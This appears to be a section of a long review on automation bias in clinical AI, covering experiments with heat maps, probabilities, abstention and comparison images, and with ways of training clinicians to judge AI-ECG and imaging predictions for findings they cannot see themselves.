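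Deferring to the tool is most dangerous when it raises no alert. The mammogram readers at Nottingham lost sensitivity because they overlooked cancers they could have found. A physician cannot see a weak ventricle on an ECG herself, but she can take the missing alert as a reason to ask fewer questions about swollen ankles and breathlessness at night. The Mayo model missed 19 of the 26 weak ventricles in the Russian population sample, and those questions would often have been a physician's only chance of finding them.

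## Experiments on how the prediction is shown

PANDA's readers saw an outline and a set of probabilities, while the cleared version of EchoNext gives a physician only a yes-or-no notice. Developers could also add a coloured map of the trace, a statement of uncertainty or a few similar cases, or have the program give no answer when its confidence is low. Each choice can make a clinician follow the tool more or less often overall, or it can help her follow correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

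Experiments that plant deliberate errors in the AI's advice can separate these effects. If a display makes readers agree more often with both right and wrong advice, it has only made them more willing to follow it. Researchers usually count that as a failure, because readers who can see the finding ought to be checking it. When readers can't see the finding, being more willing to follow the advice may still be useful. On the earlier estimate, the cardiologists using EchoNext switched to its answer in 39% of disagreements. A display that raised this to 60%, without helping them choose which answers to accept, would have raised their accuracy from 69% to 72%.

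### Highlighted regions and heat maps

The simplest way to explain a prediction is to draw a box around the part of the image that supposedly led to it. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested this on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, who each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. According to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), some saw a box, while others saw a typical image of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were accurate 92.8% of the time with the box and 85.3% with the comparison image. When the advice was wrong, they were accurate 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

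The advice was right in three-quarters of the cases, so overall accuracy was about 75.5% with the box and 70.5% with the comparison image. Physicians who copied every suggestion would have scored 75%. The box improved overall accuracy mainly by making physicians more likely to accept the advice. They also agreed with it faster, even when it was wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust", which roughly means relying on advice without verifying it.

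When the advice was correct, the box helped physicians from other fields only if the assistant's reported confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The boxes were tighter at high confidence, and non-specialists may need a tight box. The comparison images were also more typical of the disease at high confidence, and these may have been enough for radiologists without the box.

A heat map, a more elaborate version of the box, colours the regions that most affected the model's score. Regulators have hoped that clinicians would use such explanations to notice when a model's reasoning is faulty. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease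 (COPD) had caused each patient's breathing to fail. They had the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

A standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference between the biased conditions could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

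One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heat maps, which highlights the bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Every clinician in the experiment knew enough to be suspicious, since pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but some still diagnosed it in a patient who did not have it.

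Heat maps also seem to add little when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

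Heat maps are even less useful for hidden findings because they show which regions influenced a prediction, but not whether those regions contain signs of disease. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, works backwards from the predicted diagnosis to a late layer of the neural network and estimates how much each region contributed. A radiologist can look at a highlighted lung nodule and judge whether it suggests disease, but a physician can't do the same with a highlighted stretch of ECG that looks ordinary.

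*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes plausible explanations, which match what a clinician would expect, from faithful ones, which reflect the computation the model actually performed. A clinician cannot tell by looking at a plausible map whether it is also faithful. With a hidden finding, such as a weak ventricle, she cannot judge plausibility either, because she does not know where to expect its sign.

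In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict a patient's sex from an ECG, which physicians cannot do. The network was right 74% of the time on new ECGs. Two practising physicians then examined heat maps for the 15 ECGs on which the model was most certain. Neither could link the coloured areas to any consistent feature of the waveform. They had expected the colour to fall on the same part of each heartbeat, but it usually did not.

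The physicians trusted the model less after seeing the maps, although every map came from a correct prediction. Their doubts were reasonable but unrelated to whether the predictions were right. Heat maps can help a physician choose which predictions to trust only if the maps for right and wrong predictions differ in a way she can recognise. Storås and colleagues could not test this because they made no maps for ECGs that the model had misclassified.

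A heat map may still show that a model has learned the wrong thing. The review for radiologists cites models that detected a collapsed lung by recognizing the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. If maps repeatedly highlight a drain, or electrical noise on an ECG, that is a reason to doubt the model even if nobody can see the finding. The developers or the hospital can look for such patterns across hundreds of cases before anyone uses the tool. Given the experiment with biased models, it would be unwise to rely on a physician to notice the problem from a single patient's map.

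Written explanations may be worse. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that a language model's step-by-step reasoning looks like an account of how it reached its answer but may not be one, and that it encourages users to defer. They discourage asking models for reasons to show to users. They report no experiment, but their argument fits the study by Song and colleagues, in which better rationales led readers to accept more wrong suggestions even though they could compare the rationale with the scan.

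### Probabilities and stated uncertainty

A yes-or-no notice discards information that the physician cannot get from the trace. In the Russian test of the Mayo model, for example, the model gave no alert for 4,159 people at the usual cut-off, of whom 19 (about one in 220) had a weak ventricle. Attia and colleagues also tried a lower cut-off, which divides these people into two groups. Of the 1,425 who scored between the two cut-offs, 15 had a weak ventricle (one in 95), compared with four of the 2,734 who scored below both (about one in 680).

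Suppose a physician puts a patient's chance of a weak ventricle at 20%. With the Russian likelihood ratios, the absence of an alert lowers it only to about 16%. If she also knows which group the score falls in, the chance becomes either 30% or 6%. These figures are rough because there were so few cases, but the score helps to tell patients apart, and the physician can benefit from it without seeing anything in the ECG.

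Clinicians need to use a predicted probability well, but the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the model's probabilities about a quarter of the weight they deserved. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, wrong estimates made residents' management decisions worse. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to see either a probability or a yes-or-no label for a hidden finding.

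Some programs report probabilities that deserve little weight. Tang and Chen conclude from their survey of earlier work on medical language models that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, and that training models to be more accurate also tends to inflate their confidence. Their own system assigns a probability to each possible answer instead of writing the answer as text, which reduced calibration error by up to a factor of ten, with similar accuracy on most tasks. Good calibration matters more when physicians cannot see the finding themselves, because they could not tell from the traces if predictions given an 80% probability were right only half the time.

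The wording of a model's uncertainty also affects how people use its predictions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening task in which researchers compared ways of presenting this uncertainty. When it was given as a frequency, such as "20 cases in 100", people adjusted their reliance on the model more appropriately and were less prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), vague, hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate.

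Readers may agree with wrong predictions even when they see a numerical uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing a model's prediction and its uncertainty score. They agreed with the prediction in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which made them look more reliable than they were. The sample is tiny, and the experts did not classify the same cells without the scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the scores reduced agreement.

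Uncertainty displays seem more useful when they point clinicians to something they can check. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model that outlines infected tissue on MRI scans. They ran it repeatedly with parts of the network randomly switched off, and coloured the places where the results disagreed. Nine physicians rated their trust in the outlines at 3.8 out of 5 with the coloured map and 3.2 without it, and they worked faster with the map. When the outline was obviously wrong, the map marked the faulty region 80% of the time.

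Those instances came from only five scans, and higher trust does not necessarily mean better decisions. The approach still makes sense for a visible finding, because a surgeon can redraw the coloured edge. An uncertain prediction of a weak ventricle gives a clinician no edge to redraw. The review of human–AI collaboration mentions an earlier experiment in which showing confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. Clinicians almost always have this difficulty with hidden findings, so low confidence is a good reason to order another test rather than go back to one's own reading of the trace.

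### When the model abstains

A model can withhold the predictions that are most likely to be wrong and leave those cases to the clinician, instead of showing its uncertainty. This is called selective prediction, or deferral. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* reports that, on chest X-rays from patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, physicians were more accurate than the model where the model was less confident. A strategy in which the model read first and deferred when uncertain did better than either the model or the physicians alone.

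Such evaluations usually combine answers the model and the physicians have already given separately. They assume that a physician who knows a model has abstained decides as she would without one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians, again with patients who had respiratory failure.

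Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. Clinicians could give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, steroids for COPD, or any combination. They then treated six more patients with a model that scored each condition from 0 to 100. For three of these six, at least one score was likely to mislead. About half of the clinicians saw all the scores. The others saw the message that the model "defers to you" in place of each score that was likely to mislead. The table covers only the decisions for which the model was likely to mislead.

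| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still left out as many needed ones as with the wrong scores. Between the three patients without AI and the six with it, they had ticked a box confirming that the model might or might not have predicted a withheld condition. Many may still have taken a missing score as a negative prediction. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and drawn attention away from the others.

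The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also contained more physicians and older people, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for significance, so the result only suggests that experience might solve the problem. The experiment also favored abstention in one respect, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. The model therefore hid every wrong score and few right ones, and no program in a clinic can identify its own errors that well.

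Abstention makes most sense when the clinician does better than the model on the cases where it abstains. With a hidden finding, the clinician has less information than the model had. She may also mistake a missing result for a negative one. Suppose an AI-ECG gives no result for a patient whose chance of a weak ventricle was 20%. The chance is still 20%, which justifies an echocardiogram at a threshold of 5%. If she makes this mistake, she will think the chance is about 4% and cancel the scan.

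A safer design would refer the patient to another test. The notice could say that the program could not analyse the ECG, that the result is neither positive nor negative, and that an echocardiogram is advisable if the physician already suspected heart disease. Nobody seems to have tested such a message for a hidden finding, though Jabbour and colleagues appear to have found the misreading it has to prevent.

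### Judging before or after the AI

Readers can be asked to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, so that it sways them less. In the mammogram simulation by Pesapane and colleagues, this hardly protected them from wrong recommendations. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared this order with showing the AI's answer first, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading animals' X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right, so the order did not help them tell good advice from bad. They also found the advice less useful.

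Dermatologists who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were very reluctant to change their minds. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports 1,384 cases in which the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of them (10%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of them (85.6%).

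The dermatologists therefore corrected 139 wrong answers and changed 82 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 57. Had they switched every time, they would have corrected 1,384 and lost 569, for a net gain of 815. Their high rate of keeping right answers is not good evidence of judgement, because they kept their wrong answers even more often, in 90% of cases. All of them answered before seeing the prediction, so the study cannot show how much this order contributed to their reluctance to switch.

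A second look can also change how sure readers are without changing their answers. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* read mammograms, saw the AI's output and then reassessed the images. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. No group reassessed without AI, so looking twice may account for some of the increase.

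For a hidden finding, asking the physician to interpret the trace first seems counterproductive. She will usually say it looks normal and may then feel committed to that answer. She could instead write down how likely heart disease is given the patient's symptoms, history and earlier tests. This is the prior probability that Bayes' rule needs, and she can estimate it more honestly before she sees the program's alert. This version of "judge first" follows from Bayes' rule, but no experiment has tested it yet.

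### Similar cases for comparison

Another way to support a prediction is to show confirmed examples of the disease beside the patient's image, so the clinician can compare them. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) designed such a display in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. It adds four X-rays on which physicians had confirmed the suggested diagnosis. They argue that this encourages the clinician to verify the prediction, since she has to recall what the disease looks like and find it in her own patient.

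Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three under each of four conditions. The model was right on two-thirds of the images. The last column of the table is the average of the other two, weighted to match that proportion.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and optional heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
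| AI diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| Copying every diagnosis | 100% | 0% | 67% |

The paper's text gives 70% as the overall accuracy with the examples, but that matches its figure for images the model got right. The examples raised accuracy by about five points on those images but not on images the model got wrong, and the confidence intervals for the different displays overlap widely. Solomon and colleagues found the clearest improvement among radiologists who were unsure of their diagnosis, which is plausible because a radiologist knows which features to compare.

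Prinster and colleagues found that a box worked better than a comparison image, while Solomon and colleagues found a slight advantage for examples over heat maps. The two results are hard to reconcile, but neither experiment showed that its displays helped physicians reject wrong advice. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, physicians who received wrong advice did no worse than physicians who read the same X-rays without AI. These X-rays were probably difficult for everyone.

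Comparing ECGs by eye doesn't help when the finding is hidden. If EchoNext displayed four ECGs from patients with weak ventricles, all four might look as ordinary as the one the physician is reading, and so might four from patients with healthy hearts. Knowing the outcomes of the comparison cases would help her. If the program found the hospital's last 100 patients with similar scores and reported how many had a weak ventricle on their echocardiogram, she would have a probability and know where it came from, without comparing traces.

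### Keeping the result in the patient's record

Clinicians may also respond to whether the AI's output is kept after they read it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the first session the radiologists had no AI. In the other three they heard and saw results supposedly from an AI program, and the researchers had made the results wrong for 12 patients. In one of these sessions the radiologists believed that the hospital would keep the AI result in the patient's file, and in another that it would delete it. In the last session they believed that it would keep the result and also saw a box around each suspicious region.

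For the four cancers that the supposed AI labeled normal, the radiologists failed to recommend a scan in 2.7% of readings without AI, 33.0% when they expected the result to be kept and 26.7% when they expected it to be deleted. For the eight healthy patients it labeled abnormal, they recommended an unnecessary scan in 51.4%, 86.0% and 80.5% of readings, respectively. The difference between expecting the result to be kept and expecting it to be deleted was statistically significant only for the healthy patients.

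Bernstein and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with the AI feels riskier when the disagreement is recorded, because of liability as well as psychology. Their explanation is reasonable, but the effect is small and rests on few readings. With five radiologists in the analysis, eight patients make 40 readings, and 5.5% of 40 is about two. Even if the effect is real, it concerns the pressure to agree with the AI, which should apply whether the AI is right or wrong.

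With the box, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. This is odd because the AI had called those four patients normal, so none of them had a box. Bernstein and colleagues think that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for the rest. Practice is a simpler possible explanation, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time. Five radiologists reading four patients' X-rays gives only 20 readings, so the improvement amounts to two or three readings.

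If keeping the result creates pressure to agree with it, the pressure would probably be stronger for a hidden finding, because physicians cannot defend overriding the prediction by pointing to the trace. They might therefore order more echocardiograms, which would help where clinicians ignore too many correct alerts but waste scans where the disease is rare. Deleting the output would have a worse drawback: the hospital could not compare its predictions with later echocardiograms to find out how often they are right.

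### Presenting the output like a laboratory result

Bernstein and colleagues recommend treating AI feedback as extra information "akin to laboratory values". A physician can't check a blood potassium result by looking at the blood, so she compares the number with a normal range, considers whether something might have spoiled the sample, and then treats the patient or repeats the test. A radiologist is in the same position when an AI predicts a finding she cannot see in the image. The advice is slightly odd for visible findings, because she can look for those herself.

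An AI-ECG report in this style would give the score, how well the tool has performed in similar patients and the recommended next test, but no heat map. Using the Mayo Clinic's figures, it might state that 34 of every 100 patients with an alert had a weak ventricle, compared with about one in 100 without an alert, and recommend an echocardiogram. It would also list the conditions that make the result unreliable, such as a pacemaker rhythm, just as a laboratory report notes that a sample was damaged.

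Some tools already work partly like this. Clairity Breast produces a percentage, and US guidelines recommend further steps for the higher scores. The guide *From Algorithm to Bedside* has a similar requirement. The first of its seven questions for clinicians to ask about an AI tool is what decision the tool changes. By its standard, a tool without a linked action is rarely ready for practice.

The experimental support is indirect. Rechkemmer and Yin, cited in the review of human–AI collaboration, found that a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but that the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. This favours showing the model's track record over showing only a confidence score. The skin cancer experiment favours showing frequencies. The two physicians who could not interpret the ECG heat maps asked for the predicted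 probabilities and the composition of the data. Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted error rates and negative predictive values, the share of patients with a negative result who do not have the disease. However, these requests are weak evidence about what improves clinicians' decisions.

Lack and colleagues give a further reason to prefer this format. They contrast experts, to whom people defer because of their judgement, with instruments such as clocks and calculators, which people trust because of their design, their calibration and their own experience of using them. A written rationale makes a program resemble an expert, whereas a score with an error rate makes it resemble an instrument, which physicians already know can be wrong.

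The comparison with laboratories is imperfect. Laboratories check their potassium measurements against standard samples, so a value means much the same in Boston and Novosibirsk, but the meaning of an AI-ECG output varies from place to place. If the Russian clinics had printed the Mayo Clinic's figure of 34 in 100 on their alerts, they would have overstated the chance of disease almost sixfold, in a format physicians are likely to trust. The figure has to come from local patients, including some whom the tool cleared, and few hospitals have collected these data. The report should also give the chance of disease after the result, so that physicians don't have to work it out from sensitivity and specificity.

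No published experiment seems to have compared this format with an ordinary alert for a hidden finding. A useful experiment would give physicians the same patients' histories and ECGs, vary only the format, and include some false alerts. It would count the echocardiograms they order for patients above and below a sensible threshold instead of asking for a diagnosis, because the format is meant to get the test done. In the EAGLE trial, clinicians who received the Mayo model's results ordered an echocardiogram for only half of the patients it flagged.

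## Experiments on training clinicians

One way to get that echocardiogram ordered is to change the notice, and another is to train the physician who reads it. A course could teach her to recognise what the program responds to in the trace, to know when the program tends to be wrong, or to understand AI in general. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with findings that clinicians can already see. The main exception is an attempt to teach ophthalmologists to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph.

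### Telling men's retinas from women's

Neural networks can tell a person's sex from photographs of the eye, but nobody had taught ophthalmologists to do it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what a network responds to and then teach it to people. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs, all of healthy eyes so that it could not use differences in how often men and women get eye diseases.

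They then used the network to make heat maps, which mainly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also altered photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". Raising the "male" score added thick tubes that looked like blood vessels and sharpened the edges of the optic disc.

Delavari and colleagues used these pictures to list 14 possible measurable differences, such as more vessel branches in men, and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine were statistically significant. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up. Men's retinas had a greater total length of vessels, more branches and more branching points. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

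Some differences that looked convincing in the first test were not confirmed in the second. Men had clearly larger optic discs in the first 100 photographs, but in the next 400 the difference was small and not significant. The differences that were confirmed are also small. Men averaged 351 branches and women 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in each group. Given one photograph of each sex, someone who always guessed that the one with more branches was the man's would be right only about 58% of the time.

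In the teaching experiment, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs picked the man's eye in each of 100 such pairs. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown. Afterwards they judged 100 pairs again without feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the others' from 52.0% to 66.2%.

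The ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older experiment on sexing day-old chicks, in which novices who learned one distinguishing feature did as well as professionals. Finding such a feature may be much harder than learning it. Nobody in the retinal experiment practised with feedback alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the practice rather than the presentation. Delavari and colleagues also did not test whether people remembered the lesson later.

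The readers' score on pairs can be compared with the network's AUC, which was 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. The trained readers did about as well as the network did on the first set. Delavari and colleagues think people may have learned everything that had been extracted from the network. Similar scores are weak evidence for this, because the readers and the network could have used different features.

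The network also performed poorly by current standards. Poplin and colleagues had trained a network on about 1.8 million images and reached an AUC of 0.97. The trained readers beat guessing by only about a third as much as that network did, so they still miss most of what it detects.

A reader who is right in 66% of pairs cannot usefully check a model that is right in 97%, because if their mistakes are unrelated, the model is right in about 94% of the pairs on which they disagree. A similar lesson on weak ventricles could therefore backfire. A cardiologist who has learned one faint sign on the ECG might dismiss an alert because that sign is absent, even though the program also uses signs she was never taught.

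### Generated images as teaching aids

In June 2026 Ziad Obermeyer's team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported a similar search for a visible sign on ECGs. According to the reviewers' reports (*Peer Review File*, 2026), the team trained a network on 441,614 Swedish ECGs to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. A second network then showed what the first was using, in a form that a cardiologist could learn to spot, according to Scientific American. The podcast Code & Cure describes how a generator produced realistic heartbeats and a predictor altered them step by step towards higher risk, so the researchers could see what changed.

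Cardiologists already knew some of the changes as risk signs. The one new sign was slurring at the end of the R wave (the tall spike in each heartbeat) in one of the ECG's twelve leads. Patient Care Online (2026) advises primary care clinicians that the findings are not yet a reason to change practice. Before cardiologists teach trainees to look for the slur, they need to know how much of the network's accuracy it explains and whether two cardiologists agree on which patients have it.

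In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) developed a more general version for medical images. They train a classifier, then an image generator guided by the classifier. Software finds the visual attributes that most affect the classifier's answer and produces versions of an image with each attribute strengthened or weakened. A panel of experts from several fields then considers what the attributes might mean. These pairs of images show a learner what changes in a region as well as where to look, while a heat map shows only where to look.

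The risk is that the generator adds convincing details that the classifier never used. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a generator that adds signs of diabetic eye disease to photographs of healthy retinas. Six ophthalmologists found it hard to pick out the altered photograph from two real ones, but they could at least recognise the added spots as the kind of bleeding that diabetes causes. With a hidden finding, a learner cannot tell a real sign from an invented one. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes avoiding this ambiguity by not using a separate generator. Delavari and colleagues dealt with it by measuring real photographs, which seems safer before teaching anyone.

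For visible diseases, generated images mainly provide more cases to practise on without exposing patients' data. *Using artificial intelligence to improve human performance* (2024) describes an online course with 600 synthetic retinal images. *Generative adversarial networks synthetic optical coherence tomography images as an education tool* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of synthetic scans for teaching diseases of the central retina.

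Trainees can also learn to detect visible findings by seeing an AI's answers during practice. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices who trained with AI input later diagnosed cancer more accurately unaided than novices who had trained without it. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), junior radiologists who trained with an AI system reached 97.1% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for those who trained without it.

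*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes one experiment in which AI-based training helped students find hip fractures and another in which it did not help students read chest X-rays. The first group practised on 100 cases and the second on only 15, with a less accurate program. In all of these experiments, the learner could go back to the image and look for what she had missed. A physician who reviews 100 of EchoNext's alerts cannot do this unless someone first tells her what to look for.

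### Feedback on prostate MRI

A clinician who cannot learn to see the finding might still learn how far to trust the tool. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), which reports two linked studies with eight radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. Biopsies had shown which patients had cancer.

In the first study, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients alone, saw the AI's answers and then gave final diagnoses. The radiologists' accuracy was 63.2% alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI's own accuracy was 69.3%. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, the radiologists switched to it only 20% of the time.

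At least a month later, before the second study, each radiologist saw a page of results from the first. The page showed her accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with and without the AI, along with the same figures for the AI alone. It also showed how often she had disagreed with the AI, how often she had changed her mind, and how many of those changes had been right. She had to answer a question about the figures before she could continue. She then diagnosed 100 patients, this time with the AI's answer visible from the start.

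Fifty patients appeared in both studies. For those patients, the radiologists using AI were right 65.7% of the time before the feedback and 64.7% after it, while the AI alone was right 70.0% of the time. Across all patients, the radiologists' final answers matched the AI's 75.5% of the time in the first study and 78.4% in the second. Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and changed the order of the answers at the same time, so either could explain the increase.

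The feedback did not seem to raise the radiologists' opinion of the AI either. Their average rating of its accuracy fell from 2.4 to 2.1 out of 5, and their trust from 3 to 2.5. With eight people, these drops may be due to chance, but the lack of a rise is odd given that they had seen a page of figures showing that the AI had done better than most of them.

The detailed counts in the table show how often the radiologists were right when their final answer differed from the AI's. The page might have been more useful if it had included this information.

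| AI answer that the radiologist rejected | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancer" | 48 of 68 right (71%) | 46 of 72 right (64%) |
| "No cancer" | 16 of 79 right (20%) | 15 of 101 right (15%) |

The radiologists were good at dismissing the AI's false alarms but bad at finding cancers it had missed. To raise their accuracy, they needed to keep dismissing false alarms and mostly stop calling cancer where the AI had not. The feedback page gave totals that combined the two. The extra cancer calls might still be worthwhile in a clinic. In the second study, they found 15 cancers and raised 86 false alarms, which is a net benefit if missing a cancer is more than about six times as bad as a needless biopsy.

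A clinician can learn from totals only to follow the tool more or less often. For a hidden finding, that may be most of what she needs to learn, because she has little basis for judging which individual answers to follow. The prostate studies suggest that showing her the totals once will not be enough.

### Teaching a tool's error patterns

A more specific lesson teaches users, before they start work, which kinds of cases a model tends to get wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines this approach for language models, outside medicine. The paper proposes judging the lesson by whether users can then predict the model's errors, rather than by how many answers the user and the model get right together.

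That measure suits hidden findings, because a physician may know that a prediction is unreliable without knowing the right answer. For AI-ECGs, a short lesson could teach clinicians that a missing alert offers little reassurance when the trace shows a condition, such as atrial fibrillation, in which these models miss more cases. Nobody appears to have tested such a lesson. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because the radiologists studied 50 examples of the model's output beforehand and still gave its probabilities too little weight.

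### General courses on AI

A general course on AI can serve clinicians who use many different tools. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested how well physicians who had taken such a course coped with wrong advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 participants, recruited in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

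Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Only half of the second group's cases included wrong recommendations, so if these physicians did as well as the first group on the other half, the gap on the cases with wrong recommendations was about twice the average gap.

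Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians from flawed AI advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Some of the gap may also reflect the absence of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial of 58 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, reported scores of 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the averages imply a score of about 62% on the flawed cases, well above the unaided score in the earlier trial. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty.

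A later trial added warnings at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases, and three of ChatGPT's recommendations again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

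A physician who sees a red light beside a written diagnosis can reread the case and find the error, but a red light beside an alert for a weak ventricle could only prompt her to order a test or check the patient's record. For the light to be useful, the other models would also have to make different mistakes from the first. Yagi and colleagues trained AI-ECG models on data from different regions, and all of them did worse in the same kinds of patients, so a green light based on their agreement could be falsely reassuring.

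A general course for users of such tools would be more useful if it taught how prevalence changes the meaning of an alert, and why a normal-looking trace is poor evidence against it, than if it told them to "evaluate the output critically." That advice is little help to clinicians who can see nothing in the image to evaluate. Busy primary care doctors also may not read the training material at all.

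### Learning from one's own patients

Clinicians can also learn from feedback while they work. AI Consult, a language-model tool for primary care, marks parts of a visit green, yellow or red according to how serious a problem it finds. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians who used it gradually made fewer common mistakes even before an alert appeared. They could understand the criticism and apply it to the next patient. An alert for low ejection fraction gives the physician nothing similar to apply to later patients, and she learns whether it was right only if she orders an echocardiogram.

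A physician would learn slowly from her own patients' scans. At the rates in the EAGLE trial, if she ordered 500 ECGs a year, she would see about 30 alerts, scan 15 of those patients and find three or four weak ventricles. If she found three in 15, the true share among such patients could plausibly be from 4% to 48%. She would also scan about 80 patients without an alert and find roughly one case that the tool had missed.

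More years of practice would narrow that range, but her choice of whom to scan would still distort what she learns. Suppose she receives 100 alerts, scans the 50 patients who worry her most, and finds 15 with weak ventricles. Eight of the 50 patients she did not scan also have weak ventricles. That is 16%, which is above her 5% threshold for scanning, so she should have scanned all 100 patients, but she would not learn this from the scans she did.

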